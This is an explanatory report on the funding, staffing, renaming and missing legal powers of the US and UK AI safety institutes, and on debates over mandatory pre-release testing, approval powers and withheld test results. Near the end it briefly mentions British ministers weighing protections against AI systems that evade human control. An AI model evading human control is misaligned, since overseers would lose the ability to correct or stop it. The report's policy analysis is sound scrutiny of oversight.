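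According to Robusto's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, the Senate's appropriations committee backed NIST's request in full, while the House proposed $83.5 million less for the agency. Congress adopted neither plan. A law passed in March 2025 extended the 2024 funding arrangements until the end of September, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) explained in the May 2025 appeal. The institute's funding ceiling stayed at $10 million, and NIST did not get its increase.

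### Money and staff since 2025

The institute's staff soon looked less secure than its budget. In February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. According to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025), the plan targeted people still on probation, which typically covers the first year in the job. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the savings "would be trivial" compared with the harm to national security. These reports described a plan and do not establish how many people lost their jobs. The institute continued under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

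Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI in fiscal 2026, including "up to" $10 million on CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. This slightly supports Donelan's argument, since CAISI had colleagues at NIST with a larger AI budget than its own. NIST's total funding rose sharply, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) attributed most of the rise to earmarks. Funding for NIST's own research fell by $13.3 million.

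| Fiscal year | NIST in total | NIST without earmarks | US institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,460.0m | $1,157.0m | up to $10m |
| 2025 | $1,157.0m | $1,157.0m | up to $10m |
| 2026 | $1,847.1m | $1,183.9m | up to $10m |
| 2027 (White House request) | $854.0m | $854.0m | $28.0m |

The administration that made the 2027 request had seemed ready to gut the institute little more than a year earlier. In their June 2026 update, Gates and Szakal said the request would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, though other accounts put the starting figure at $10 million. The extra money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and for the study of Chinese models. The same request would heavily cut funding for the rest of NIST.

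IFP calculated that CAISI needed $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million a year to do everything the administration had assigned to it. It estimated CAISI's actual operating budget at about $15 million, counting both the appropriation and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. IFP also calculated that matching Britain's spending as a share of the national budget would take $850 million a year. That figure compares the two countries' priorities but is a poor measure of need, since the United States does not have to spend ten times as much as Britain to test the same models.

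By July 2026 even the White House accepted that CAISI was short of money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that experts could easily earn more in the private sector. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had sponsored a bill proposing $20 million a year for CAISI but thought the center would need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Such a bill would not guarantee the money. Congress set funding targets for NIST in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, but NIST's later budgets fell short of them.

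Britain's AI Security Institute has had steadier funding. DSIT (2025), the UK's science and technology department, budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough "to maintain current operations". The budget falls by about 9% after 2025–26 and then stays flat, with no allowance for inflation, but it broadly keeps the promise of funding to the end of the decade. The institute also funds outside researchers, with more than £15 million in grants.

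*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, put the American body's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If the federal loan is counted, the ratio of British to American funding in fiscal 2026 was a little over 5 to 1. Both ratios are well below the 12.5 to 1 of the first reports, mainly because they compare funding over a single year. The American appropriation had not grown since 2024.

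By then the US body had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Neither NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* nor DSIT's budget plan gives staff numbers. The Associated Press described the American body as "tiny" and reported that staff had left. The US government had hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. This turnover may make recruitment harder even if Congress provides more money.

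## Whether testing without legal powers could make AI safer

Without legal powers, even a well-funded institute with full access to a model can only report what it finds. Many critics in 2024 thought this was too little, because a company could release a model despite a bad result. They wanted legal powers to back the tests, but often did not distinguish between three kinds. A power to demand access would oblige a company to hand over a model, and perhaps its training data and documents. A power to set conditions would let officials require further tests or stronger safeguards before release. A power to block would let them stop the release.

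Neither institute had any of these powers. The UK government had ruled out a regulatory role in its institute's founding paper, and the American institute belonged to NIST, which writes voluntary standards. According to a study summarised by Whittaker, of the law firm Burges Salmon, the British, American and Japanese institutes all lacked regulatory powers.

A power to demand access would have settled the spring 2024 dispute over unreleased models, but companies could still have ignored what the testers found. A regulator that could block a model but not examine it would have to rely on what the company said about it.

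### The first complaints

David Reed, chief knowledge officer of DataIQ, a company that serves data professionals, dismissed the memorandum as "sound and fury signifying nothing" in DataIQ's *International collaborative AI safety agreement signed*. He thought the two governments had only agreed to work together on tests that a 2023 American executive order had already outlined. The BBC observed that AI companies in both countries were "mostly regulating themselves", and that regulators had yet to curtail anything the companies wanted to do. RANE, a risk analysis firm, pointed out that companies had no legal duty to change a product because of what the UK institute found.

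Reed went too far when he called President Biden's executive order "not binding". TIME reported that the order required companies developing powerful models to disclose the results of safety tests. The law firm Linklaters likewise wrote, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, that Biden's order had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. Reed's stronger objection was that the order covered only models five times larger than any then in use. If he was right, its requirements would have had little effect until the next generation of models arrived. Even then, companies would have had to report their test results but would not have had to pass any test.

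The order did not last long enough to have much effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Because one president can easily undo another's executive order, critics who wanted lasting duties needed legislation.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which follows companies' human rights records, criticised what the tests would cover. It republished extracts from TIME's report, *U.S., U.K. Announce Partnership to Safety Test AI Models* (Henshall, 2024), and wrote in its headline that the two countries had acted "without explicit mention of human rights", but did not elaborate. Raimondo had told the BBC that the partnership would cover risks to "our broader society" as well as national security. Those risks could include discrimination or surveillance, but her statement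 did not commit the institutes to test for either. Legal powers alone would not have resolved this complaint, since an institute can act only on the risks it measures.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument

In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute made the fullest early case for legal powers. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of people in AI companies, universities and civil society, and to specialists in the safety rules of industries such as pharmaceuticals.

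They first pointed out that a developer can train a model on the questions testers will ask, so that a good score reflects memory, or choose the tests on which its model does well. Many evaluators they interviewed said companies preferred to measure performance, or safety problems that might embarrass the companies, over problems that might do more harm to society. The Ada Lovelace Institute added that existing tests were especially poor at assessing effects on minority groups. Keeping test questions private reduces the risk that developers will train models on them, but government testers still have to decide which harms to look for.

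The next premise was that testing a model provides little evidence about the safety of a product built on it. A product's safety depends on who uses it, for what purpose and how it changes their behaviour, and a laboratory test cannot capture all of this. The argument is strong for a chatbot that gives medical advice but weaker for the dangers the two governments cared most about, because a model that can plan a cyberattack keeps that ability in any product that does not restrict it.

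The UK institute could not block a release or attach conditions to it, so nobody was legally required to act on a bad result. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to testing new drugs against standards that the drug company alone had set, with a regulator that could not refuse approval. It concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

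It therefore wanted Parliament to let the institute and other regulators demand access to models, training data and documentation, block dangerous releases, and remove unsafe products from the market. It thought Britain could impose the access rules alone, as a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people, although it preferred that Britain act with the United States and the EU.

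If companies can game the tests, and the tests reveal little about products, a regulator that blocks models based on them will often be wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute replied that approval powers give regulators the leverage to set standards, so the tests would improve once companies had to satisfy the regulator. That is plausible, but the regulator would still have to make its first decisions using the poor tests.

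Tests without approval powers can help a company that wants to fix a fault, and published results can influence customers and lawmakers, so the claim that testing is "only meaningful" with such powers is also too strong. The UK government intended its institute's findings to inform later regulation. In 2024, however, the public had little evidence that companies changed their models because of government tests.

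The Ada Lovelace Institute was milder in a later report, which ITPro covered soon after the 2024 election in *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. The institute's associate director, Andrew Strait, called evaluations "worth investing in" as one tool among several. The report still recommended that regulators be able to block releases that appeared unsafe.

### How far the comparison with medicines holds

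The comparison with drug regulation explains well why companies cooperate with a regulator. A drug company runs expensive trials because it cannot sell the drug without approval. The company may help decide what a trial should measure, but the regulator makes the final decision. In 2024, an AI company could release its model whether or not it took part in a government test.

The comparison with drugs is less helpful when it comes to what the regulator would approve. Officials can weigh a medicine's benefits and harms for a particular group of patients because it has a stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose or typical user. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself made this point to show the limits of model tests, but it is also a reason against approving models as if they were drugs.

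Involving sector regulators, as proposed, would avoid some of the difficulty, because a health regulator, for example, can judge a diagnostic tool against its stated purpose. But no sector regulator approves tools for making weapons or breaking into computers, so someone would still have to examine the underlying model for those abilities.

Medicines and models also differ in what happens after a mistake. A regulator can order a drug off the shelves, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. This strengthens the case for a decision before a downloadable model is released.

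The Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026 compared AI testing with car safety testing. US officials crash vehicles with dummies inside, publish the results and set national safety standards. Because car buyers can use the published results, the tests have some influence even if no official bans a model. An AI institute's tests would have similar influence only if it published its findings.

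### The case for waiting, and for an adviser

Ministers did not seek legal powers in 2024. Donelan told TIME that it would not be right to "rush to legislate", because a new law might hold back the industry or soon be out of date. Kevin Cochrane of Vultr agreed. He told Capacity that AI, at least in its current form, "moves too quickly to effectively legislate", but that governments could update guidelines as the technology changed.

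This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a weaker one against legal powers, since Parliament can create a power and let a specialist body decide when to use it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper that drew on industry, universities and civil society, proposed this approach, with a law that would leave matters such as risk thresholds, access to models and methods of measurement to bodies that could revise them.

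The Tony Blair Institute nevertheless opposed making the UK institute a regulator. It argued that companies worked with the UK institute because they saw it as a trusted technical body, and that enforcement duties would damage that relationship. An engineer is probably franker with an adviser than with an official who can stop a launch. The think tank wanted the UK institute to have a legal foundation and operational independence, with any enforcement left to another body. It pointed to Britain's National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers.

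Separating the tester from the enforcer would preserve some but not all of that trust, because a company would still have reason to be cautious if the tester passed its findings to a regulator.

Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said repeatedly that a Labour government would require companies to share the results of their safety tests, instead of relying on voluntary agreements. RANE reported that he also planned a statutory code for AI developers. These plans would have ended some of the secrecy, but they were more modest than what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted. Officials would have received the results of tests that companies had designed and run themselves, but would not necessarily have been able to examine the models or stop their release.

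### What became of Britain's AI bill

Labour won the election in July 2024, and Kyle became science and technology secretary. According to press reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, his department planned a bill to make the companies' existing safety commitments binding and turn the UK institute into an arm's-length body. Sixteen companies had made such commitments in May 2024 at the Seoul summit, the successor to Bletchley, promising to set limits for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay within them. A law that only made those promises binding would have held companies largely to limits they chose themselves.

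The bill was slow to appear. In August 2025 the government was still preparing a consultation on it, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). By October 2026, ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including no statutory access to models, no requirement for safety evidence before release, and no powers to restrict or halt deployment. These three gaps closely match the three powers that critics had wanted in 2024. The committee praised the UK institute's work but warned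 that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee action when the government and a company disagreed about a model's safety.

The government had already moved towards a narrower measure. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to identify and report serious AI incidents. He also told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control, although no British official had the power to stop them.

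A week later the government proposed an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a far more sweeping measure, though it appears to be the same amendment. Smith wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could fall under the law because an energy company or data centre used its model.

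Smith feared that government testers would do too much, whereas the dominant fear in 2024 was that they would do too little. She objected to the lack of parliamentary scrutiny and thought Britain was following the EU. She also warned that a country dependent on American and Chinese models could lose access to them, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The figures show that developers sometimes treat Britain as a secondary market, but a frontier testing law cannot explain the British delays because Britain has no such law.

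Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds made a similar argument on 6 December 2026, when he rejected mandatory testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he feared that a British law could cut the country off from technology developed overseas. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), had called for independent researchers to examine advanced models before commercial release, comparing this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Reynolds's concern is reasonable for a country with few frontier developers, but avoiding legislation had not secured access, since the UK institute had lost early access to Mythos 5.1 three months earlier without any such law.

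The government preferred an international agreement, which it hoped to pursue during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had not ruled out acting before those negotiations finished.

### From safety to security

Both institutes changed their names in 2025 without gaining any of the three powers. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argued that their purpose had narrowed. She defines security as protecting AI systems from attackers and malicious users, and safety as also covering accidents and harm to individuals or society.

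She reported that the UK institute had replaced references to "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists working with the American institute. These changes strengthen the human rights complaint of 2024, because the institutes were now giving less attention to some of the harms that concern human rights lawyers.

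Rachovitsa's claim that both bodies "now focus only on security risks" is somewhat overstated for Britain. In October 2026 the UK institute was helping to plan the response to incidents involving AI agents, and ministers were considering protections against systems that evade human control. Those dangers can arise without an attacker. The renamed institute also planned to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. It still needed companies' agreement to test their closed models.

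The American institute, now CAISI, depended on the same kind of agreement. The Congressional Research Service noted that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The Commerce Department had created the institute without a specific law from Congress, which made it easier for the executive branch to redirect its work.

### The American order of June 2026

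President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies would develop a classified process for measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

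The order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST would only be among those they consulted.

None of this created a power to demand access, and the order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) considered the new arrangements significant even though they were voluntary. The Congressional Research Service noted that they could fail if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

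The Congressional Research Service also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. So a government could restrict a frontier model even though its testing institute had no power to do so. But this kind of intervention is a poor substitute for the system the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed, in which developers would know the standards in advance and regulators would apply them to every company.

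The White House completed the voluntary testing framework in August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It covered cyberattacks, and the government invited companies to take part. Outsiders could not assess the details because the administration had not released the text, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit.

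### The end of public results

The administration had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) covered the instruction on 10 June, eight days after Trump signed the order. Keeping some results secret can be justified, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, but that does not justify withholding every result.

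Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded to the reports with a letter of protest to two White House officials on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the National Security Agency's role but asked the officials to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings helped other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned businesses about security weaknesses in its models. Because DeepSeek's models were open, CAISI could inform their users without the company's cooperation or any power to block a release.

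Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the Associated Press (AP) found in November that CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISSI's leaders to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account from The Information, which said that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, both of whom Budd had written to.
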